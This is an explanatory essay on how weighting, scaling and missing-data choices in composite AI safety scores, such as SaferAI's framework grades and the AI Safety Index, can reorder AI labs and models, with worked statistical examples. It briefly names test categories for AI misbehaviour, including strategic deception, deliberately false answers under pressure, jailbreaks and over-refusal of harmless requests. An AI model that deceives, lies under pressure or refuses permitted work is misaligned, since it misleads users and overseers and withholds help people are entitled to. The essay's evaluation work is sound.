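# How weighting choices in composite safety scores can reorder AI models and labs

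## What a composite safety score is and how its ranking can change

A composite safety score is a single number that combines many measurements of an AI model or company. Each measurement is called an indicator, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or an expert's grade for a company's whistleblower policy. Publishers usually group related indicators into domains, give each domain a sub-score, and combine the sub-scores into a total that they use to rank the models or companies. International bodies and newspapers have ranked countries and universities this way for decades, and much of the theory comes from people who studied those rankings. Someone has to decide how much each part counts, and reasonable people may decide differently.

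A small change in the weights can change which company ranks first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) graded the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will find and contain catastrophic risks from their models. It used 65 indicators in four domains, each weighted at 25%. Anthropic ranked first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from risk governance (who decides, who checks, who can object), where it scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%. If the weight of governance were reduced to less than about 19% and the difference split equally among the other three domains, the same scores would put OpenAI first.

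### From indicators to a total

The standard reference for building such a score is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote with country rankings in mind. It divides the work into ten steps. The builder defines the concept, selects indicators, fills gaps in the data, examines how the indicators move together, and puts them on a common scale. The builder then weights and aggregates the indicators, tests the robustness of the result, examines what drives each total, compares the score with related measures, and presents it. Several of the steps before weighting can also change the ranking.

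The choice of indicators is one thing that can change a ranking. Stelling and colleagues graded only what a company's framework commits it to, leaving out model cards and research papers, and Meta came out just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that uses a wider range of evidence, Google DeepMind had 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project was designed to measure. That seems right, because changing the weights on written commitments can't make them measure safety research.

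Missing data can also change a ranking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes a report card on AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, partly using a survey that four of them did not return. Stelling and colleagues score a practice at 0% when a framework does not mention it. They concede that a company with strong practices but sparse documents may score below one with weaker practices and fuller documents. Builders of a score also cannot assume that data is missing at random. The OECD notes, for example, that people with high incomes are less likely to report them, and that no statistical test can reveal this kind of gap.

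Two closely correlated indicators may measure nearly the same thing, which then receives both their weights. In an index of how ready firms are for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD does not automatically treat such a pair as double counting, since the builder may have good reason to care about both, but someone has to decide whether it is.

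The weights in a composite score are not always visible. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in six domains, weighing the 37 indicators at their own discretion. They used no formula within a domain, so outsiders can't recalculate the grades with different weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The totals are still reported to two decimal places, and in July 2026 a difference of 0.01 separated Z.ai in fifth place (0.88) from Alibaba Cloud in sixth (0.87).

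SaferAI specifies a weight at every level of its score, and multiplying these weights gives each indicator's share of the total. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a sheet from an earlier round in which risk identification gets 25% of the total, the classification of known risks gets 40% of that, and good coverage of the risks in the literature gets 50% of that. Coverage therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5%, of the total score. The expertise of outside red teams (people who attack a model to find its hazards) makes up 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33, or about 0.5%. Coverage thus counts about ten times as much as red-team expertise, a ratio that doesn't appear on any single line of the sheet.

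Most builders aggregate the weighted parts by adding them up, though some use a geometric mean or take the worst part's score as the total. The OECD advises builders to then reconstruct the score with other choices, by dropping an indicator, filling the gaps in the data differently, or changing the scale, the weights or the aggregation rule. Uncertainty analysis measures how far each rank moves under these changes, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the movement. When the *Handbook* came out, very few studies even mentioned the uncertainty.

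### When one total beats another

Write xᵢ for a company's score on part i after all parts are on a common scale, and wᵢ for the nominal weight of that part, meaning the weight that stands in the formula. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The composite score is a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Now take two companies, A with scores aᵢ and B with scores bᵢ, and subtract one total from the other:

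S(A) − S(B) = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

A ranks above B exactly when this sum is positive. If two companies score the same on one part, that part has no effect on which of them ranks higher, whatever its weight. In the AI Safety Index, six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, so even a reader who cares only about that domain learns little from it about the order of those six.

A dominates B if it scores at least as high on every part and higher on at least one. A then ranks above B under any set of positive weights, because every weighted difference in the sum (A minus B) is zero or positive, and at least one is positive.

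Checking for dominance takes some care because published grades are coarse. In the AI Safety Index, Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grades as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in the sixth, governance, where it gets a D- and Z.ai gets an F. Based on these letters, Alibaba Cloud should rank higher under any weights, yet Z.ai has the higher total. This is probably due to rounding, since each letter covers a range of averages and Z.ai may be higher within several of those ranges. Domain scores also depend on how their indicators are weighted, so a company that leads in every domain but trails on some indicators might lose its lead if those weights changed.

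Without dominance, some weights favor A and others favor B. Pick a part on which A leads by d points. Suppose that on the remaining parts, averaged in their existing proportions, B leads by e points. If the first part has weight w and the others share 1 − w, A's margin is wd − (1 − w)e. The two tie when

w* = e / (d + e)

This is the break-even weight, above which one company leads and below which the other does. In the opening case, Anthropic leads on governance by 14 points and OpenAI leads by an average of 3.33 points across the other three domains, so w* = 3.33 / 17.33, or about 19%. The break-even weight also depends on which domains receive the weight taken from governance. If it all went to risk treatment, the other domain in which Anthropic is ahead, governance would have to fall to about 16% before the two companies tied. If it all went to risk analysis and evaluation, where OpenAI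 has its widest lead, they would tie at 20%.

When a composite score is a weighted sum, the ratio of two parts' weights determines how many points on one part make up for a point lost on the other. If the first part has twice the weight of the second, a company can lose one point on the first, gain two on the second, and keep the same total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, treat this ratio as a rate of substitution.

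People rarely set weights by deciding how much of one indicator they would trade for another. In one common procedure, experts instead distribute 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to those they find more important. The OECD calls this an inconsistency between how builders think of weights and what the weights do. In its example, an index of countries' technological achievement, equal weights would make it acceptable to give up 2% of a country's patents in return for 2% more electricity consumption. Likewise, an expert who gives dangerous-capability testing and whistleblower policy a quarter of the weight each has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that a point gained on policy makes up for a point lost on testing. Every weighted sum allows this kind of offsetting, which is called compensation.

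### How the scale changes the rate of exchange

"Point for point" applies only to results on the common scale. Raw results come as percentages, counts, letters or hours, and normalization makes them comparable. There are three usual ways to normalize. Here X is a raw result, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are calculated across all the models in the comparison.

- Min-max: x = (X − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). The worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1.
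- Z-score: x = (X − mean) / standard deviation. Every test then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- Rank: x = the model's place in the order, for instance the number of rivals it beats.

Min-max scaling divides raw scores on a test by the range of results, and z-scoring divides them by the standard deviation. Each raw point therefore adds the test's weight divided by that spread to the composite score. Normalization works like a second set of weights, which depends on the models or labs being compared and which nobody has to justify.

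Suppose three models take two safety tests. A scores 90 and 50, B scores 80 and 56, and C scores 70 and 40. The scores span 20 points on the first test (70 to 90) and 16 on the second (40 to 56). Min-max scaling turns A's scores into 1 and 0.625, and B's into 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, A's composite score is 0.81 and B's is 0.75, so A ranks first.

Now a weak model, D, is added, with scores of 20 on the first test and 48 on the second. The range of the first test grows from 20 to 70, while the range of the second stays at 16. A still has 1 and 0.625, for a total of 0.81. B's 80 on the first test was halfway between the worst and best scores, but it is now close to the best, at 0.86, and B's total rises to 0.93. D finishes last with 0.25. B now ranks first, although neither A's nor B's test scores have changed and both tests still count for half.

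A scores ten points higher than B on the first test, and B scores six points higher than A on the second. Before D was added, one point on the second test counted as much as 1.25 points on the first, so B's six-point lead was equivalent to 7.5 points, less than A's ten. After D was added, one point on the second test counted as much as 4.38 points on the first, so B's lead was equivalent to about 26 points. The weight on the first test at which A and B tie rose from 43% to 72%. The table gives both tests equal weight throughout.

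| Scaling | First-test points that one second-test point is worth: A, B, C | The same with D added | Leader among A, B, C | Leader with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw points) | 1 | 1 | A | A |
| Min-max | 1.25 | 4.38 | A | B |
| Z-score | 1.24 | 4.71 | A | B |
| Rank | no fixed rate | no fixed rate | A and B tie | A and B tie |

Z-scores don't prevent this, because D increases the standard deviation of the first test just as it increases the range. Ranks resist outliers but discard the margins, so A's ten-point lead and B's six-point lead each become one place, and the two models tie. Ranks also depend on which other models are included. If D had scored 52 on the second test, it would have ranked between A and B there, making B's lead on that test two places and putting B first overall.

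The OECD reports a starker example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Seven indicators rank four countries, and a country earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The totals are 13 for country a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. If d is removed and the scoring becomes two points for a first place and one for a second, the order of the other three reverses, with c on 8, b on 7 and a on 6.

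A builder can prevent most of this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 for both tests, A has 0.70 and B has 0.68 whether or not D takes part. Both lab scorecards use fixed standards, so a new company cannot change the others' scores. Stelling and colleagues grade each indicator from 0% to 100% against a written description, and the Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to apply absolute standards. The scale still determines how many points on one test make up for a point lost on the other, but the builder now sets that number by deciding what deserves a 0 and what deserves a 100.

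Min-max and z-scores come out the same in any unit of measurement, but the unit can affect scores under some other methods, such as dividing every result by the leader's. In an OECD example using temperature and humidity, a country's score rises slightly from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit.

Spread also explains why an indicator's nominal weight can misrepresent its influence, meaning how much it drives differences in the final score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally and takes a plain average of the three. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two, and none of the three are correlated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average. The dean can fix this by using z-scores. But if teaching and administration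 have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, so publications have less influence despite the equal weights.

### Measuring how far two rankings disagree

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

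In the example of four models above, raw averages give the ranking A, B, C, D, and min-max scaling gives B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs of models, the two rankings order only A and B differently, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If the second ranking had been B, C, D, A, the three pairs that include A would be ordered differently and the other three the same way, so tau would be 0.

Tau has two limits for league tables. First, it treats all places alike. Tau would also have been 0.67 if C and D had traded places and A had kept the lead, though readers care far more about first place than about third. Second, one swap lowers tau less as the list grows. Twelve companies make 66 pairs, so if only the top two trade places, tau is still 0.97, and a publisher can truthfully report near-perfect agreement between two rankings with different winners.

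High agreement is still informative about the list as a whole, and some composite scores have it. In *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index*, Bouka and Moulaye Ismail (2026) followed the OECD's approach to rank 185 economies by how fragile their container shipping links are, using rank normalization and equal weights. They then tried other weights and scales and ran 1,000 simulated variants. Spearman's coefficient, another measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, stayed above 0.95 throughout. This is probably partly because some of the components rank the economies almost identically, since two of them have a rank correlation of about 0.99. Changing the weights has little effect when economies that do well on one component also do well on the others, and it has the most effect when competitors have close scores but different strengths, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in SaferAI's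 grades.

### Which other weights are worth trying

If neither of two companies dominates the other, some weights rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. A critic who dislikes a ranking can therefore usually find weights that overturn some part of it, and a publisher who likes it can find weights that protect it. The existence of a break-even weight, at which two companies tie, proves very little. It matters when the weight is defensible, meaning that an informed person might have chosen it for a stated reason before seeing the ranking.

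The OECD holds that weights are value judgments whichever method produces them, and that there is no objective way to set them. It demands that builders state their aims at the outset, document their choices, and test whether the result serves those aims. The order matters because builders can easily justify their weights afterwards. Even then, two sets of weights can both serve the stated aims and rank different models or labs first.

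*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), for example, ranks 36 countries by their activity in AI across eight domains. A panel of experts helped set the weights, and responsible AI received a lower one because the team had few indicators for it beyond counts of conference papers. That reason concerns the data and doesn't depend on which country benefits. But the OECD points out that weights based on data quality favor whatever is easy to measure, and responsible AI counts for less in this ranking partly because so few people have found good ways to measure it. The tool also lets users set their own weights, which is a good way to explore a ranking, but adjusting them until a favorite country comes first does not justify the resulting ranking.

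In SaferAI's grades, a governance weight below 19% puts OpenAI first, and there are reasonable arguments for weights on either side of that threshold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still being developed. A reader might conclude that good governance provisions are easier to achieve and should count for less than a quarter of the grade. The same researchers observe that strong governance can keep competitive pressure from eroding safety practices, which supports a weight of a quarter or more. Someone could have made either argument before seeing the grades and without mentioning Anthropic or OpenAI. A governance weight of 2% would also put OpenAI first, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it in advance.

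## The case for equal weights

Many publishers give every part of a score the same weight so they don't have to defend any particular weight. Readers can check a plain average by hand, and nobody can accuse the publisher of adjusting the weights until a favorite came first. Defenders also argue that when most indicators favor the same companies, almost any sensible weights produce nearly the same order, so debating them would change little.

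### Predicting with crude weights

Much of the statistical argument comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined how well crude weights predict an outcome measured later, such as a student's grades. A statistician with enough past cases can fit the weights by finding the ones that would have predicted those cases best. Dawes compared fitted weights with equal weights, random weights, and the judgment of people who saw the same information. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague randomized only the sizes and made every indicator count in the right direction. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome.

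| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 graduate students | 0.19 (23 students only) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the average judge in all three rows, and better than fitted weights in both student samples. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample behind them. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per indicator to do better than equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and only 11 test scores, which probably explains why fitted weights did better there. The AI Safety Index has nine companies and 37 indicators, which is fewer than one company per indicator.

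A composite safety score also has no outcome to fit its weights to, because nobody can yet look up how safe each company turned out to be. Dawes describes a similar problem at a graduate school that wants to select for "professional self-actualization" but cannot measure it. The school can still add up the things it expects to go with that quality, such as test scores, past grades and letters of recommendation. Equal weights are a sensible default for safety scores too. But without an outcome, nobody can show that they predict safety well, and their success with student grades is only weak evidence about AI companies.

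Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to prove that equal weights predict an outcome almost as well as the best possible weights. He assumed that k indicators are uncorrelated and standardized (converted to z-scores), and that the best weights for predicting a standardized outcome are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If every weight is replaced with 0.5, the loss in explained variance for each indicator is the square of the error in its weight. Wainer put the expected total loss at k/96, but the average squared error over that range is 1/48, so the loss should be k/48, or about 6% of the outcome's variance with three indicators.

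Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a more serious problem with Wainer's theorem. When indicators are uncorrelated, the squares of the best weights add up to the share of variance the indicators explain, which cannot exceed 1. The squares of four weights that average 0.5 already add up to at least 1, so the theorem covers three indicators at most. Rozeboom still agreed that equal weights come close to the best ones under fairly wide conditions, and worked out those conditions.

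### When different weights give nearly the same order

An older result suits safety scores better because it doesn't require an outcome to predict. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, considered indicators that all correlate positively with one another. According to Wainer's summary of the theorem, if there are enough of these indicators, virtually any two weighted sums of them will be almost the same. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies this to organizations that choose candidates from the top of a list, and concludes that the weights are unimportant because changing them barely changes the order.

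Anyone can calculate how similar two weighted sums are. Let u and v be two sets of weights, and let R be the table of correlations among the standardized indicators. The correlation between the two totals is

u′Rv / √(u′Ru × v′Rv)

The numerator is the covariance of the two totals, and u′Ru and v′Rv are their variances. If two indicators correlate at r, the totals under 50/50 and 80/20 weights have a covariance of 0.5 + 0.5r. The variance of the 50/50 total is also 0.5 + 0.5r, and the variance of the 80/20 total is 0.68 + 0.32r. The totals therefore correlate at 0.9 / √(0.9 × 0.936), or 0.98, when r is 0.8, but at only 0.15 / √(0.15 × 0.456), or 0.57, when r is −0.7.

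If the scores follow a normal distribution, these correlations also determine how many pairs of companies the two sets of weights would order differently.

| Correlation between the two indicators | Correlation between the 50/50 and 80/20 totals | Pairs in a different order | Expected number among 12 companies (66 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6% | 4 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% | 11 |
| −0.7 | 0.57 | 31% | 20 |

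Even a correlation of 0.98 leaves about four pairs in a different order, and one of those pairs may be the top two. A few swaps matter little to an employer who hires the best 50 of 500 applicants, but they can change the winner that a publisher announces. Negative correlations are also plausible in safety testing. If models that refuse dangerous requests more often also refuse harmless ones more often, a score that rewards the first behavior and penalizes the second will depend heavily on the weights.

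For longer lists of indicators, Rozeboom derived an approximation. Let ρ be the correlation between the equally weighted total and a total with other weights. Let V be the standard deviation of those other weights divided by their mean, which measures how uneven they are. Then, on average,

ρ² ≈ 1 / (1 + V²(1 − α))

Here α measures how consistently the indicators agree. For n standardized indicators with an average correlation of r̄, it equals n r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) r̄). Weights of 80/20 have a V of 0.6, and for two indicators the formula gives exactly the correlations in the table. Uneven weights change the total less when there are more indicators. Ten indicators with an average correlation of 0.3 have an α of 0.81, and weights with the same V of 0.6 would still give a total that correlates with the plain average at about 0.97.

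The Future of Life Institute's domain grades correlate far more closely than that. On the grade-point scale, the average correlation between the six domains is 0.85 across the nine companies, which gives an α of 0.97. Most other sets of domain weights should therefore produce totals that correlate with the published ones at 0.99 or more, although companies with totals as close as those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could still change places.

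Rozeboom's formula describes the average effect of changing the weights, and some changes have a much larger effect. Suppose an index has two tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and two tests of honesty. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds do not correlate. If one critic gives 40% to one test of each kind and 10% to the other, the new total correlates with the plain average at 0.98. If another critic uses the same four weights but gives 40% to each jailbreak test and 10% to each honesty test, the correlation falls to 0.86. Shifting weight between two similar tests therefore matters little, but people are likely to disagree about how much jailbreak resistance should count relative to honesty, and that choice matters a good deal.

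Wainer also tells builders to drop any indicator if they do not know which direction is good. This can be hard to determine for AI companies, because one that discloses many incidents may be unusually careless or unusually open. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, rates AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape those systems, and does not penalize disclosed incidents. Disclosure counts in a company's favor if it also publishes an analysis of what went wrong. A builder who treated disclosed incidents as a sign of poor safety would give the indicator the opposite sign, and no set of positive weights can correct that.

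### What the weights are equal across

Publishers apply equal weights at different levels. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight but leaves the weights within them to its reviewers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford University research center CRFM, scores 13 companies on what they disclose. It uses 100 indicators for a total out of 100, so each indicator is in effect worth one point. Mushkani gives equal weight to four groups of indicators, and to the indicators within each group.

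The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that ranks models by their average result on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The tests cover:

- willingness to answer virology questions that could help someone do harm
- resistance to jailbreaks
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- willingness to give deliberately false answers under pressure
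- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

Each test counts for a sixth of the score. The last two place the model in a fictional text-based world, so behavior there makes up a third of the score, twice the share of dangerous biology. Grouping the tests by type of hazard and weighting the groups equally would give different shares.

Equal weights for domains generally mean unequal weights for indicators. In the AI Safety Index, three domains have 4 indicators each, and the others have 6, 9 and 10. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the 4 governance indicators makes up 4.2% of the total, and each of the 10 on information sharing makes up 1.7%. A company's legal structure then counts two and a half times as much as its decision to publish the standing instructions it gives its models. Giving all 37 indicators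 the same weight would remove this difference, but it would raise information sharing from 17% of the total to 27% and cut existential safety from 17% to 11%. A publisher who chooses equal weights therefore still has to decide whether to apply them to domains or to indicators.

The level at which weights are equal also affects how easily a builder can change the balance without changing a weight. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to its current-harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The domain still makes up a sixth of the total, now divided among nine indicators instead of seven. In an index that gives every indicator one point, adding two indicators on a topic would increase that topic's share. The builder of such an index can make a topic count for more by splitting it into several indicators, and still truthfully describe the weights as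 equal.

The Transparency Index shows how much scores and rankings can change while the weights stay equal. Its 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, adding new topics and making several old indicators stricter. The average score fell by 17 points to 41. Among the six companies Stanford CRFM has scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. Companies also changed what they disclosed, which may have contributed to these shifts.

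Missing evidence can make weights differ between companies. In one version of Mushkani's score, indicators without evidence drop out of the average. Suppose a group of ten indicators makes up a quarter of the total score. If a company has evidence for only two of them, each counts for an eighth of its total, compared with a fortieth for a company with complete evidence. This matters in practice because evidence covered only about 15% to 40% of the indicators in Mushkani's first results. For purchasing decisions, Mushkani recommends another published version, which keeps the weights the same for every company by scoring missing evidence as zero.

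### Equal weights and unequal influence

The main objection to equal weights is that they do not give the parts equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues illustrated the problem with their university dean, and they also measured it in six published indices of countries and universities. Their measure is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For indicator i and composite score S, it is

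ηᵢ² = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

For life expectancy, the ratio is based on the average composite score of countries at each level of life expectancy. It is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all the scores. If the ratio is 0.8, holding life expectancy fixed would remove 80% of the variance in the composite score, on average. When the averages lie on a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the score. Paruolo and colleagues fitted smooth curves because many of the relationships are curved. The ratios in one index can add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators account for some of the same variance.

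The table gives some of their results.

| Index | Part | Nominal weight | Influence (correlation ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Survey of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 0.21 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | School and university enrollment | 11% | 0.81 |
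| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Education | 33% | 0.87 |
| | Income | 33% | 0.90 |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 0.76 |
| | Human development | 20% | 0.50 |

In the Times Higher Education ranking, the survey of employers has half the nominal weight of the teacher-student ratio but more than twice its influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrollment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The index's four indicators correlate strongly, and Paruolo and colleagues call its weights "little more than cosmetic." Similarly, the indicators in the Shanghai ranking of universities have weights of 10% or 20%, but their correlation ratios range from 0.65 to 0.88.

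Equal weights came close to equal influence in the 2010 Human Development Index, but not in the African index, where rule of law has much more influence than the other four parts. The largest gap between weight and influence was in the Sustainable Society Index, which gives two of its five parts a weight of two-sevenths each. Holding one of them fixed would remove about two-thirds of the variance in the total, while holding the other fixed would remove less than a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this to negative correlations among the parts.

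The AI Safety Index has a similar difference in spread. Grades for existential safety run from F to D+, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 grade points, while governance grades run from F to B, with a standard deviation of about 1.04. Each domain has a nominal weight of 17%, so the best company in each domain gains 0.22 points over the worst from existential safety and 0.50 from governance. Despite the equal weights, when the letter grades are averaged, existential safety contributes 11% of the variance in the totals and governance 20%.

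Measuring influence by the correlation ratio gives a different result for the same grades. Nine companies are too few to fit anything more complex than a straight line, so the ratio is estimated by the squared correlation with the total, which is 0.90 for existential safety and 0.94 for governance. The two values are close because the only three companies that pass existential safety are also the top three overall. Current harms has the least influence by this measure, at 0.67, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earn a C- there and do much worse in most other domains. A publisher who wants to equalize influence would first have to choose between equalizing each domain's contribution to the gaps between companies and equalizing its agreement with the final order.

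### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that equal weights make a grade point worth the same in every domain and were never meant to equalize influence. Existential safety currently separates the companies less than governance does because most of them fail it. But if a failing company earned an A there, its total would rise by 0.67 points, the same as for going from F to A in governance.

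Standardizing the grades would equalize their spread across categories, but a step from F to D+ in existential safety would then count nearly twice as much as the same step in governance, only because no company does well in existential safety. This is a strong argument against standardizing when scores use fixed standards, as they do in the AI Safety Index. It is weaker for an average of raw test results, where the spread may reflect how hard the test's designers made the questions.

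Unequal weights may not solve the problem either. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each part its stated influence in five of their six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index. In four of the five, some weights would have to be negative, so a country or university could lower its score by improving on those parts. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, but the two parts that were supposed to count equally got weights of 41% and 16%, which would be hard to explain to readers. As one remedy, Paruolo and colleagues suggest telling users how much influence each part has, which a publisher can do while keeping equal weights.

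Equal weights can also settle a dispute between people who cannot agree on priorities. Dawes recounts a case from 1974, when the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They arrived at three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding harm in effect received two-thirds of the weight. But all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any weights would have selected one of those eight. The selected bullet stopped attackers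 more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

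## The case for weights that state what matters most

People who reject equal weights point out that a plain average is also a choice of weights. The OECD says equal weighting does not mean "no weights" and can hide that the builder had no evidence for it or could not get people to agree on anything else. In the Center for AI Safety's equally weighted Risk Index, a model's score stays the same if it becomes ten points less overconfident on academic questions but ten points worse at refusing dangerous virology questions. A publisher who would not accept that trade-off has a reason to use other weights.

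Advocates of unequal weights usually want catastrophic failures to count for more than minor ones. The idea of expected harm (the probability of each failure multiplied by the damage it would do) supports this and suggests how much more they should count. If one extra point on indicator i lowers the probability of a failure by kᵢ, and the failure would do harm hᵢ, the point prevents kᵢhᵢ of expected harm, so

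wᵢ ∝ kᵢhᵢ

Suppose one failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as another, but a point on its indicator lowers its probability by only a hundredth as much. Its indicator should then have ten times the weight. When a disaster is rare or has never happened, nobody has good figures for either the harm or the change in probability, so builders ask people for their judgment on both. Specialists may know something about how far a test result changes the chance of a disaster. But how bad one kind of harm is compared with another is a question of values, on which a virologist, for example, has no more authority than anyone else.

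### Turning judgments into weights

*Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists budget allocation and the analytic hierarchy process as the two typical ways to get weights from experts.

In budget allocation, experts distribute points among the parts of a score, and the builder averages the results. Suppose a score has three parts: refusing to help with biological weapons, honesty under pressure, and avoiding offensive language. If three experts allocate 70/20/10, 60/30/10 and 20/40/40, the average is 50/30/20, which none of them proposed. The OECD recommends the method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because dividing points among more puts experts under serious cognitive stress.

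The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces this task with simpler questions. An expert compares two parts at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an expert considers weapons refusal 3 times as important as honesty, honesty 3 times as important as inoffensive language, and weapons refusal 5 times as important as inoffensive language. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals, so honesty is 1/3 as important as weapons refusal.

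| | Weapons | Honesty | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Honesty | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Language | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

These answers don't quite fit together, since 3 × 3 is 9 and the expert said 5. If they did fit, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the table by the column of weights would return the same weights times n, the number of parts. When the answers conflict, the method looks for weights that the table still multiplies by a single number, λ:

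Aw = λw

A is the table and w is the column of weights. Any w that solves this equation is an eigenvector of A, and the one with the largest λ is the principal eigenvector. Scaled to add up to 1, it gives weights of 0.637 for weapons refusal, 0.258 for honesty and 0.105 for language. These weights solve the equation because the first row gives 1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 = 1.94, which is 3.04 times 0.637, and the other rows give the same multiple apart from rounding. Weapons refusal gets about 6 times the weight of language, a compromise between the 5 that the expert stated and the 9 that the other two answers imply.

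The largest λ also measures how much the answers conflict. It equals n if they are perfectly consistent and is greater otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − n) / (n − 1), which here is 0.019. Dividing it by the average index of tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three parts, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. If the ratio is above 0.10, the usual advice is to ask the expert to reconsider. If this expert had called weapons refusal only twice as important as language, the ratio would have been 0.22. A low ratio shows that an expert's answers are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

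The number of comparisons grows quickly, because n indicators form n(n − 1) / 2 pairs. SaferAI's 65 indicators would need 2,080 comparisons. Grouping the indicators reduces the work. The 20 governance indicators would need 190 comparisons in a single list, but only 44 if experts compared the six groups with one another and then the indicators within each group.

A builder can keep a separate set of weights for each kind of user instead of averaging their different preferences. Suppose model X scores 90 on weapons refusal, 70 on honesty and 60 on language, and model Y scores 80, 75 and 95. With the weights above, X leads by 82 to 80. A school choosing a tutor for young children might prefer weights of 20/30/50, and Y would lead by 86 to 69. The builder still has to decide which kinds of users get their own weights and what each kind cares about.

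### SaferAI's nested weights

Stelling and colleagues set their weights according to how important they judged each indicator to be for effective risk management. Below the four equal domains, many of the weights are unequal. On the sheets that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, which include *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Risk Governance* (2025), decision-making counts for 25% of governance, advice and challenge, audit, and oversight for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Multiplying down the branches gives these shares of the total:

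| Indicator | Weights along its branch | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying which risks the company leaves out | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.0% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.3% |
| Using external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Having a procedure for go/no-go decisions | 25% × 25% × 25% | 1.6% |
| Having an executive risk officer | 25% × 20% × 17% | 0.9% |
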